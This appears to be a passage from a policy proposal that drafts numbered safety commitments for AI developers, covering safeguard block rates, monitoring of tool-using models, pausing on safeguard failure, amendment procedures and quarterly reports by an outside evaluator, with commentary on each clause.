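3. "On every platform that offers our models, our safeguards will block at least [x]% of attempts, in tests the evaluator keeps current, to get help with mass-casualty weapons or working attacks on critical infrastructure. Exemptions require identity checks and continued monitoring."

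The percentage is an absolute floor, and current tests keep it from becoming outdated. The second sentence stops the developer from using exemptions to open the model to almost everyone. An annex should give concrete examples of forbidden help.

4. "We will log and monitor all training and internal use in which a model can act through tools. We will not use a new model for capabilities research until it has completed the tests in Annex A."

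The second sentence fixes the tests and leaves the number of days open. A longer waiting period can depend on rivals and belongs in a separate clause.

5. "If one of these safeguards falls below its standard, we will stop the affected work within [24] hours and resume when the evaluator confirms that we have repaired it."

Without this line, a developer could admit a failure and continue the work. The line gives the evaluator considerable power, and some companies will refuse it. A weaker version would let the board restart the work over the evaluator's objection if it published both opinions.

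6. "If we confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, we may shorten our release schedule and relax refusals outside line 3. We will publish the evidence and end these changes when the rival corrects the problem."

   This is the only downward condition. It preserves a limited threat, but the developer still has to complete its safety tests.

7. "We may strengthen this clause at any time. Any other change requires the consent of our board and an independent trust, published reasons and six months' notice, unless the evaluator confirms that it reduces no protection. The present text applies until the change takes effect."

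This line makes the rest hard to escape. It requires the trust's consent. If it required only consultation, the board could go ahead over the trust's objection. The last sentence prevents a gap like the one after OpenAI's August announcement. The company should protect the trust's own powers with the same procedure.

8. "An outside evaluator with employee-like access will report publicly each quarter whether we have kept each line. We may redact technical details but not the answers."

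The evaluator's access is part of the clause, so reducing it counts as an amendment under line 7. The reports also cover amendments, including any change the company calls a clarification.

9. "This clause is part of the framework that we publish under applicable law."

In California, this brings the core under the legal duty to follow a published framework. The law would still let the developer amend it, so line 7 has to set a stricter procedure for amendments.
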